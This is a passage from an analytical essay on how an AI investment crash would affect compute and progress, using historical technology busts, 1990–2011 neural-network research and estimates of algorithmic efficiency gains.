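Governments were already putting money into AI and its supply chain, though mostly not as a rescue. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company. That summer the Pentagon offered four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. In November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

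Other governments made larger promises. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. Japan had promised at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, and China had set up a third state chip fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX became one of the first shareholders in Stargate.

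The commitments with a stated price total about $145 billion, less than a fifth of the $777 billion forecast for the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 alone. Governments will spread the money over several years and put much of it into chip factories, and some of it may never arrive, since these are announcements from 2024 and 2025. Strategic Computing cost about $2.7 billion in today's money, roughly what the hyperscalers would spend in 31 hours at the rate forecast for 2026.

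If the companies' spending fell by a third, governments would have to spend around $260 billion a year to replace it. The programmes announced so far are far smaller than that, though a war or an open technological race with China might lead governments to spend that much.

### Whether governments would pay in a slump

The 1980s support the view that rivalry increases public spending. Even governments that disliked intervention spent heavily on computing because they feared competition from Japan. But rivalry did not protect AI from the 1986 cuts, which spared missile defence and soldiers' pay. AI has a stronger case for protection today because it is already widely used, and a government that relied on it for defence would find it hard to let the suppliers fail. These are better reasons to keep existing systems running than to finance the next generation of data centres.

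The 2025 refusals are weaker evidence than they look. In January 1990, George H. W. Bush's White House was similarly hostile to the high-performance computing plan, which several advisers regarded as industrial policy. "Potato chips, semiconductor chips, what is the difference?" one of them reportedly asked. About a year later, the administration included the programme in its own budget. Sacks's argument also applies only if a single company fails. If investors withdrew from all the leading developers at once, no healthy rival would be left to take over.

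Debt is the main difference from the 1980s. When Symbolics and the expert-systems companies declined, no bank was in danger. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Warren warns that companies can borrow so much that the government has to save them to protect the economy. Albergotti replies in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (2025) that technology companies are not like banks, and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. He is right that few people would lose their savings if a chatbot company closed. But lenders and suppliers have since taken on tens of billions of dollars of exposure to AI developers, which makes Warren's scenario more plausible than it was in November 2025.

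The effect on compute would depend on the kind of support. A guarantee on new loans, such as Friar described, would help companies build more data centres. A rescue after a crash would mainly protect lenders and keep existing data centres running, so the stock of chips would hardly grow.

Supporting research would be far cheaper than replacing private construction. OpenAI's budget for research and development compute in 2025 was about $9 billion, almost exactly what the US government agreed to pay for its stake in Intel. A government could afford to keep a leading laboratory's experiments going through a slump, but it would have to still believe in AI after investors had stopped, which DARPA did not in the late 1980s.

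## Railways, electricity and telecoms as alternative precedents

Railways, electricity and the internet all went through investment busts, and a decade later people were using them more than ever. These general-purpose technologies are the main alternatives to the AI winters as precedents. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compares the AI boom with the booms in canals, railways, 1920s electrification and dot-coms. In each case a real breakthrough drew in more capital than the returns justified, and a recession followed.

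### British railways after 1847

Britain's Parliament authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 4,538 in 1846, during the railway mania, and only 8 in 1850. Construction spending lagged behind authorisations, peaking in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3 per cent of GDP, according to figures compiled from modern scholarship in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). By 1852 it had fallen by 78 per cent.

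Almost all the money for the railways came from individuals, including Charlotte Brontë. Her shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 but had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Investors had hoped for profits of 10 per cent a year, but in 1850 the railways' revenue, before running costs, was 5.2 per cent of the capital invested.

Companies kept building because a finished line would at least earn a small return. The network grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 7,336 in 1852, and revenue rose from £8.4 million to £15 million. Traffic was spread thinly at first, and revenue per mile fell by 27 per cent between 1845 and 1848. It did not fully recover until 1856.

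Large-scale building resumed in the 1860s, about fifteen years after the peak. In *The railway mania of the 1860s*, Odlyzko (2022) writes, "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Investors still distrusted ordinary railway shares, so financiers sold them bonds and preference shares, which pay out before ordinary ones. The financiers raised about £170 million, and the network grew by half in a decade. But railway shares crashed again in 1866 and 1867.

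An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, made money for its investors. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, recounts that it looked like a failure when share prices fell, but the lines then opened and did well. A fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that the underlying investment was a mistake. The success of the 1830s lines helped to mislead investors in the 1840s.

### American electric utilities in the Depression

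American electricity companies expected to spend $3.256 billion on construction in the four years to 1931, according to a newspaper item of the time, *$700,000,00 To Be Spent During 1931*. That averages $814 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of American GDP in 1929. The companies still planned to spend $700 million in 1931, well after the stock market crash. But *Time* reported in 1940 that utilities' spending on new plant had fallen from $740 million a year in the 1920s to an average of $340 million a year between 1933 and 1939. Lower prices explain part of the drop, but spending had not recovered by the end of the decade.

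Utilities could not pay for their own growth because they needed $3 to $7 of plant for every dollar of annual revenue (Morehouse, 1954, *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry*). Before 1935, holding companies controlled most of the larger utilities. Samuel Insull, who ran a famous group of them, said in 1929 that a disastrous slump was "practically inconceivable" (quoted in Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*). His trusts had borrowed heavily and collapsed in 1932 (Flesher, 2022, *Insull Utilities Trusts Collapse Prompts New Federal Regulation*). General Electric lost its most important market but survived the 1930s by selling refrigerators and irons to households.

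Electricity sales fell by about a seventh between 1929 and 1932, because factories were closing, and passed their 1929 level in 1935. By 1939 output was about 40 per cent above 1929 and electricity companies had more than 28 million customers, according to a yearbook entry on utilities, *1939*. Many power stations lasted 35 years or more, so those built during the boom were still there to meet demand when it recovered.

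The economic historian Paul David used electrification to explain why the benefits of a new technology can arrive decades after it does. Factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison opened his first power station, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The electricity market also shifted slowly away from lighting, which still brought in 61 per cent of the industry's revenue in 1917, down from 85 per cent in 1902, although output had grown tenfold (Gould 1946, *Electric Light and Power*). If AI is similar, companies could keep getting more out of existing models for years after the models stopped improving.

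### Telecoms after 2000

Telecoms companies spent more than $100 billion laying fibre-optic cable across the United States in the late 1990s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the peak of telecoms investment at about 1.5 per cent of GDP.

Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which would multiply it by more than 65,000 in four years. In fact it doubled about once a year, as Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed at the time. The internet was also only a small part of what the networks carried. Slides by Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, break down the bandwidth of American long-distance networks at the end of 1997:

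| Use | Share of bandwidth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% |
| Internet | 10% | 100% |

At these rates, total demand after four years is 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴, or about 4 times the original level. Potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same period, so potential capacity per unit of demand rose about 125-fold. Even if all demand had then doubled every year and nobody had added any capacity, this ratio would have taken seven years to return to its original level.

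Only a factor of five in the 500-fold figure came from adding cable. The other factor of 100 came from equipment that sent more data through each fibre. AI could develop a glut of compute in the same way if the efficiency of chips and algorithms grew faster than demand, although 2026 rental prices point to a shortage.

The crash hit equipment suppliers and shareholders, while total revenue from telecoms services kept rising. American carriers roughly halved their capital spending by 2003. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78 per cent and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Investment in information technology as a whole took even longer to recover. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that it did not pass its 2000 share of GDP until about 2025, when it reached 5 per cent.

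| | British railways | American electric utilities | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak investment, share of GDP | 7.3% (1847) | About 0.8% (around 1930) | About 1.5% (around 2000) |
| Fall in investment | 78% in five years | 54%, from the 1920s to the 1933–39 average | About half in three years |
| Main losers | Individual shareholders | Investors in holding companies | Shareholders and equipment suppliers |
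| Use after the peak | Revenue up 79% in five years | Down a seventh by 1932; up 40% by 1939 | Internet traffic still doubling each year |
| Recovery of investment | About 15 years | More than 10 years | About 25 years, for all information technology |

As a share of GDP, AI investment is already larger than telecoms investment was. Wachter and Wachter put the hyperscalers' capital spending at 1.2 per cent of American GDP in 2025 and a forecast 2.4 per cent in 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the American boom, since some of the money is spent abroad.

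### How the choice changes the forecast

The AI winters suggest that after a crash the field would lose its researchers and its reputation, and customers would abandon the products, whereas railways and telecoms suggest that investors would lose a great deal of money while use kept spreading. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a version of the second outcome as a "profitability bust", in which the economy gains from AI but the companies that built it do not earn enough to pay for their investment.

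The economist Carlota Perez has turned cases like these into a general theory. In an installation period, speculative money pays for new infrastructure. A crash follows, then a deployment period in which the technology becomes cheap and spreads through the economy. Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, thinks AI is approaching the turning point between the two periods. Perez, however, has treated AI as part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, and on that view its turning point may already have come with the dot-com crash. Her theory describes past booms better than it predicts when the next bust will come.

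Investment can fall very far in a technology bust, so past busts do not rule out a compute slowdown. If AI spending followed the path of British railway investment after 1847, while chips kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, annual purchases of computing power would stay between roughly the peak-year level and a quarter above it for four years. In the fifth year they would reach 1.6 times the peak-year level. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the crash and nobody retired any chips, installed computing power would still grow about 4.7-fold in five years, a severe slowdown from the almost 100-fold growth expected on the old trend.

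Railways and telecoms are less helpful for choosing between a plateau and continued progress, because use would probably grow under either.

### Four tests for choosing

Whether AI is more like expert systems or railways depends partly on things that people can check before a crash.

British railways already had paying customers in 1847, when they earned £8.4 million, about a fifth of what they spent on construction. AI companies also have large revenues. Anthropic's were running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so EconoFact's remark in December 2025 that income from AI software was "quite limited" is out of date. The Price of Thinking's *The boom* contrasts around $650 billion of planned capital spending with the about $12 billion a year that American consumers spend on AI services, but the comparison leaves out business customers.

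The utilities are a more useful comparison. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the hyperscalers will have spent about $900 billion more in 2024–26 than if they had stayed at their 2022 level. At the utilities' ratio of $3 to $7 of plant per dollar of annual revenue, that requires $130–300 billion of extra revenue a year, and probably more, since chips lose value much faster than power stations. Anthropic's sales are a substantial part of that, but some of the sector's revenue is less secure than it appears. BIS describes cloud companies and chipmakers that invest in AI developers, which then commit to buying computing power or chips from them. If outside investors withdrew, part of that revenue would disappear.

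Paying customers are also not enough to prevent a winter, because expert systems had them.

The test that best separates the two classes is whether a technology stays useful without further improvement. A railway or a fibre cable keeps working as built, whereas expert systems went out of date whenever a customer's business changed. Today's language models seem closer to the railway. BIS reports that studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50 per cent, and American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth, partly because they hired less. A developer that stopped training larger models could still sell its existing ones for these uses.

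The evidence for whole companies is weaker. EconoFact cites studies by the MIT Media Lab and McKinsey which suggest that most businesses had not yet earned meaningful returns from AI by late 2025. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, describes corporate projects stuck at the pilot stage, though an analyst at the research firm Forrester told her that customers were lowering their expectations rather than leaving. For the whole economy, BIS cites estimates of less than 1 per cent extra productivity growth over a long horizon. Both David's account of factories and the theory that AI is overrated would lead us to expect this pattern of large savings on single tasks and little effect on profits. We could tell the two explanations apart by seeing whether companies keep paying for AI once the novelty has worn off.

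Wachter and Wachter are much more optimistic, estimating that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. They calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are investing, and also consider scenarios for further advances. This method assumes that investors' expectations are roughly right, so it would have wrongly predicted excellent returns on British railways in 1847.

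**Dependence on debt.** In the 1840s, the law generally limited railway loans to about a quarter of a company's capital, so the losses fell mainly on shareholders. In the 1860s, banks ended up with many of the bad loans and cut their lending, which deepened the downturn, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. AI companies increasingly rely on borrowing, which makes their situation more like that of the 1860s. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private lenders charge AI companies about the same interest as they charge other borrowers, while share prices imply exceptional growth. Either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are expecting too much.

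Debt affects how much a crash harms everyone else. It is less useful for predicting whether people would keep using AI, because a bankrupt company's customers can switch to one that survives.

**Reuse of assets.** The new owners of a bankrupt railway could still use its track. Like railways, AI chips are specialised, and *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, warns that companies forced to sell them in a crash would get very low prices. In its model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level because companies are racing for a few dominant positions. A fire sale of chips would ruin some owners but give surviving developers and universities cheap compute.

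But they would not have it for long. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre. Chips lose value far faster than track or fibre, so only the buildings and power connections would last as railways did. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) is therefore too confident in comparing AI infrastructure with railways and unused fibre. But it is right in its broader argument that AI can work as a technology even if today's investments fail, and that the returns depend on how quickly organisations adopt it.

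The first two tests favour the technology busts over the AI winters as precedents, and whether a technology is useful without further improvement deserves the most weight. The other two suggest that an AI bust could do more damage than the telecoms crash and leave less behind. The Economist reached a similar view after roughly scoring ten historical bubbles and finding only three, all nineteenth-century railway busts, worse than a potential AI crash.

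A crash is not certain, either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that standard statistical tests find too many bubbles when a general-purpose technology is spreading. After removing an estimate of the technology's real effects, they still find a bubble in dot-com shares between December 1999 and March 2000, but none in AI shares from 2020 to 2025. But their adjustment can hide a bubble, because a boom itself raises the investment and patent figures they use to measure the technology's effects.

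### Small classes and mixed forecasts

Both classes of precedent are tiny, and people chose their members after seeing how things turned out. AI winters are known for their funding cuts, while railways, electricity and the internet are known because they succeeded. Anyone who defines the second class as technologies whose use kept growing after a crash assumes what the comparison is supposed to test. Canals belong in that class as much as railways do, but railways made many of them redundant.

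One reply is to use both classes, the AI downturns and the technology busts, and give each a weight. They could be used, for example, to estimate the probability that a crash in AI investment would turn into a winter. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases by adding one to the number of times something happened and dividing by the number of cases plus two. If both AI downturns count as winters, the rule gives (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75 per cent. If the doubtful one in the 1970s does not count, it gives 50 per cent. With no winters among the three technology busts, it gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 per cent.

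Even the zero for telecoms is disputable, because after 2000 Lucent made deep cuts at Bell Labs, its research laboratory, and the number of American students choosing computer science roughly halved by the middle of the decade. Counting telecoms as a research winter would raise the 20 per cent to 40 per cent.

| Weight on AI winters | Only the 1980s downturn counts | Both AI downturns count | Both count, and telecoms too |
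|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| 50% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% | 47% |

These are the chances of a winter *given* an investment crash, so the overall chance is lower. They depend almost as much on how one classifies the telecoms bust as on the weights. The selection of cases probably also exaggerates the gap between the classes. A complete list would probably make AI's record look better and the other technologies' records look worse.

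Given the four tests, a weight of 20 to 30 per cent on the AI winters as a precedent seems reasonable. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance that a crash in AI investment would turn into a winter, or closer to one in two if one counts telecoms research as having had a winter too.

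## What neural-network research achieved on little computing power, 1990–2011

A crash in AI investment less severe than an AI winter would probably lead to a plateau, with progress coming mainly from better algorithms. Neural-network researchers worked in roughly those conditions between about 1990 and 2011, with little money and mostly ordinary computers. Their record is the closest past test of this prediction.

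A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, even in a network with several layers. Interest picked up in the mid-1990s, but Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

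### From postcodes to photographs

The first well-known success was reading digits. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears and has far fewer weights to learn. In 1996 the technology went into NCR's cheque-reading machines.

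In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network design for sequences such as speech and text. Earlier networks for sequences rarely learned connections between distant steps, because the correction from backpropagation usually shrank as it passed back through the sequence. An LSTM's memory cells preserve both the information and the correction over hundreds of steps.

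Most researchers preferred rival methods that achieved more with little computing power. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution, so training doesn't have to be repeated from different starting points. Boosting combines many crude rules, each trained mainly on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used boosting to detect faces in video in real time on an ordinary PC.

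In 2006, Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks, which have many layers. The group trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network with backpropagation. This pre-training gave backpropagation a good starting point, which deep networks seemed to need.

Researchers then switched to graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. GPUs do many simple multiplications at once, and neural networks consist largely of such multiplications. In 2009 a group at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. In 2010 researchers in Lugano set a record for recognising handwritten digits using plain backpropagation, a big network and a GPU. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two later projects. Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a network that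 recognised cats, and in 2013 another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Most of the field changed its mind in October 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15 per cent, while the other entrants had about 25. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reproduces an email in which LeCun explained the result. He described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and credited a very efficient GPU program, which trained the network in about a week on one machine and let the team spend eight months trying variations. LeCun was describing his own invention, but the chronology supports his account.

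### Ideas that paid off at once and ideas that waited

| Idea | On the machines of the time | Once more compute arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (1989) | Read postcodes and cheques | Took over image recognition after 2012 |
| Support vector machines and boosting (1990s) | Widely used within a few years | Lost ground to neural networks |
| LSTM (1997) | Solved small test problems | Ran speech recognition and online translation by 2016 |
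| Neural language models (2000) | Predicted words somewhat better, but trained slowly | Led to today's language models |
| Layer-wise pre-training (2006) | Made deep networks easier to train | Mostly abandoned for image recognition |

Support vector machines and boosting produced useful results quickly because they suited small computers and small datasets. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* credits the neural language model with introducing a new way to represent the meanings of words, but that model took more than a decade to produce useful results.

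Pre-training gives less reason to expect that algorithms can sustain progress during a slowdown in compute growth. It worked around a training difficulty that mostly went away with faster chips, more labelled images and a few simpler techniques. Some research done during a compute shortage will likewise be useful mainly while the shortage lasts.

Small experiments can also understate how good an idea is. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

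### Rerunning the 1989 digit reader

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader to find out how many of the improvements made since then would have worked on the original computer. LeCun's group had 7,291 training images, each 16 by 16 pixels, and a network with about 9,760 adjustable numbers. Training took 23 passes through the images, or three days on a Sun workstation, and the network then misclassified 5 per cent of about 2,000 test digits.

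Karpathy repeated the training on his laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the original. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank similar ones from a larger collection. His copy of the network misread 4.09 per cent of the test digits. He then added methods developed later, one after another, keeping the network the same size.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
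| Plus a modern measure of error during training | 4.38% |
| Plus a modern procedure for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| Plus training images shifted by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout (switching off units at random during training) and simpler units | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 training images | 2.74% |
| Later methods with 50,000 training images | 1.25% |

Later methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent on the same data, but they needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost 12 days on the Sun workstation. Extra data alone cut the errors by a third, but Karpathy passed through the 50,000 images 100 times, which is 30 times the original amount of training and would have taken the Sun about three months.

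After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions only help much larger networks, and a miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

So better methods could have achieved a lot on the hardware of 1989, but finding them on it would have taken much longer. Karpathy already knew which methods to try, including dropout, which researchers discovered in 2012 on far faster machines. At 12 days per run, the old workstation could finish about 30 experiments a year, while Karpathy's laptop could finish one in about five minutes.

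### Better algorithms in other fields

Grace studied six areas: satisfiability (SAT) problems, which are a kind of logic puzzle, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. In many of them, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, roughly half of that from better hardware. Grace warned that some of the examples were well known because progress had been fast.

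Machine learning did worse, with steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence were right about 90 per cent of the time in 1992 and 93.2 per cent in 2008, though the tests were not strictly comparable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of Grace's that language software typically made quick early gains, after which even enormous effort brought small ones. People working through a plateau would see roughly this pattern, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. AI Impacts, which studies past technological progress, later added a note that machine learning had sped up since the study.

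Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) covers 113 families of algorithms drawn from 57 textbooks, rather than only famous examples. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. Nearly half of the families had barely improved since their discovery, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but each family averaged fewer than two improvements after its first algorithm. Progress across a whole field can still look steady if its programs combine many small improvements. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008.

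Algorithms improved more on larger problems. With a thousand items to process, only 18 per cent of the algorithm families had improved faster than hardware, but with a billion items 43 per cent had. For example, a new method that needs log₂ n steps instead of n is twice as fast for 4 items and four times as fast for 16. Algorithmic progress therefore helps most with large problems, which usually need large computers as well. These percentages do not apply directly to neural networks, which give approximate answers, but the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is a similar effect.

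### Swapping old and new software and hardware

Running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones compares the two sources of progress more directly. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for SAT problems, in which the task is to determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many the best program of each generation solved.

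| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three programs from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Best of three programs from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

The new computer alone added 20 solved problems and the new software alone added 33. Together they added 122, more than twice the sum. In both generations of software, the program that did best on the 2019 computer did worst on the 1999 one, so someone who could test only on the old computer would have picked the wrong program both times. These results come from a single set of problems and may differ for others.

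Chess provides similar evidence. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, could examine. At the speed of a 1994 desktop PC, it played at Kasparov's level, which IBM needed a supercomputer to reach in 1997. However, Hippke left the memory at modern levels, and a participant in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalls that PCs of that type typically had only 4 to 8 megabytes. Stockfish's advantage over older programs also shrank on still slower machines, and slow hardware weakened a chess program based on a neural network more than it weakened Stockfish.

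Hippke then ran the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, but affordable PCs had become only about 8 times as fast over that period. Giving the old version 8 times the compute closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, so better software accounted for the rest. Hippke tested only very short games.

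*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes much more progress to compute. It found that compute explained 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance in five fields, including 88 per cent in chess. But it compared programs from 1957 to 2019, and programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster. A statistical comparison can easily attribute some of the gains from better methods to hardware. Hippke's experiment separates the two better because it changed one at a time, though it covers only eight years. Thompson and colleagues also found that steady gains in all five fields required exponential growth in compute, which is more worrying if that growth slows.

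Even a swap experiment can exaggerate how much progress would survive a slowdown. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano distinguishes software improvements that help on any computer from those that only adapt programs to bigger machines. If compute stopped growing, researchers could keep making the first kind, but they would have no bigger machines to adapt to. A reader added the example of KataGo, a program for the board game go. It plays well on one processor core because its developers trained its neural network on modern hardware, which nobody could have done on the old machines that can run the program.

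### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost. Most of their components existed by 1989, but most researchers did not accept them as promising until more than twenty years later.

Ordinary processors of the time handled instructions largely one after another and fetched data through a narrow channel to memory. This suited programs with varied logical steps, but a neural network repeats the same multiplication on large blocks of numbers. Several specialised machines of the 1980s had many processors, but their makers designed them mainly for logic programs. Chips made for neural networks never sold well enough to pay for repeated redesigns. GPUs succeeded because video game players had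 already paid for their development.

Hooker may give hardware too much of the blame. Researchers in 1990 also had no photo collection comparable to ImageNet, and Karpathy's test shows that more data would have helped even with the old network. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

The theory still matters for a slowdown because chips have become more specialised. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about designs that compete with the transformer. It also notes that hardware can speed up research by concentrating it on ideas that already run well. Researchers with a fixed stock of today's chips would probably keep improving transformers, but they would struggle to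 test an idea that needed different chips. When Hooker was writing, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30–80 million, and few companies would pay for that during a slump.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware as well. It recommends writing algorithms for expected chips before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them. This works best while manufacturers are still releasing new designs.

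### Small budgets on improving computers

Funding was scarce from 1990 to 2011, but compute kept growing, since the stall at 1 MIPS that Moravec described was over. Karpathy's figures imply that LeCun's 1989 training run took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, counting the backward calculations as twice the work of the forward ones. AlexNet, in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 8 million times as much. Both runs took a few days on a single machine. Training compute had doubled about once a year for 23 years, almost entirely because a modest budget bought better hardware. AI chips have recently improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, and at that rate the same increase would take about 40 years.

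The period is therefore a fair test of what happens when budgets stay small and chips keep improving. Researchers made steady progress and produced several of the ideas behind modern AI, even though funders and most colleagues were focused on other approaches. That supports the plateau prediction over a winter in capability. It is much weaker evidence about a slowdown in which chips stop improving too. The best clue to that case is Karpathy's rerun, where better methods turned a poor digit reader into a good one but could not make it recognise photographs.

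Today's researchers would enter a slowdown in a better position. There are far more of them, and they can test ideas on systems that do useful work, whereas workstations in 1990 were too weak to show what deep networks could do. But histories of the period make it look more productive than it felt, because they focus on the ideas that eventually worked. Nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising on small machines but failed on larger ones.

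The period ended abruptly. In about three years, GPUs made methods developed over two decades practical to use, and error rates that had been falling slowly dropped by two-fifths in one contest. A long compute slowdown could also end with sudden progress, when better chips or new money let researchers test ideas that their old machines had been too small to run.

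## How far today's algorithmic gains depend on compute

Neural-network researchers made progress on small budgets between 1990 and 2011, but their computers got faster every year. For algorithms to sustain progress while compute grew slowly or not at all, researchers would have to keep finding new methods that yield gains. Limited compute could make this harder, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, and because some methods save much compute only in very large training runs.

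### Measuring the compute saved each year

Developers rarely train the same model with both old and new methods, so researchers usually have to infer how much compute the new methods save by comparing models that also differ in size, data and date.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law in which error falls as a model gets more adjustable numbers (N) and more training data (D):

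error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors each year, and chose the factors that best fitted the models. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two factors together gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given performance. That compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

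In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability instead of prediction error, by placing 179 models and 38 standard tests on a single scale. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

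Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year in total. With training compute frozen, they would have improved slightly more than half as fast, provided that researchers had still found the better methods and those methods had worked just as well.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho also covers estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and gives a best guess that includes post-training.

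| Estimate | Compute saved each year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with newer data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are so wide partly because estimates depend on the level of performance researchers choose. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to recognise 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every three weeks. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two well-known estimates of three- to fourfold gains a year concern the cost of training, while a third concerns the cost of running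 a finished model.

A more serious problem with the 2024 method is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute that developers need for the same capability. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how such differences can distort the result. If developers with better methods choose to use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, β, at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. If this bias explained the whole ninefold gap, correcting for it would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two figures could differ for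 other reasons, and the bias could also run the other way.

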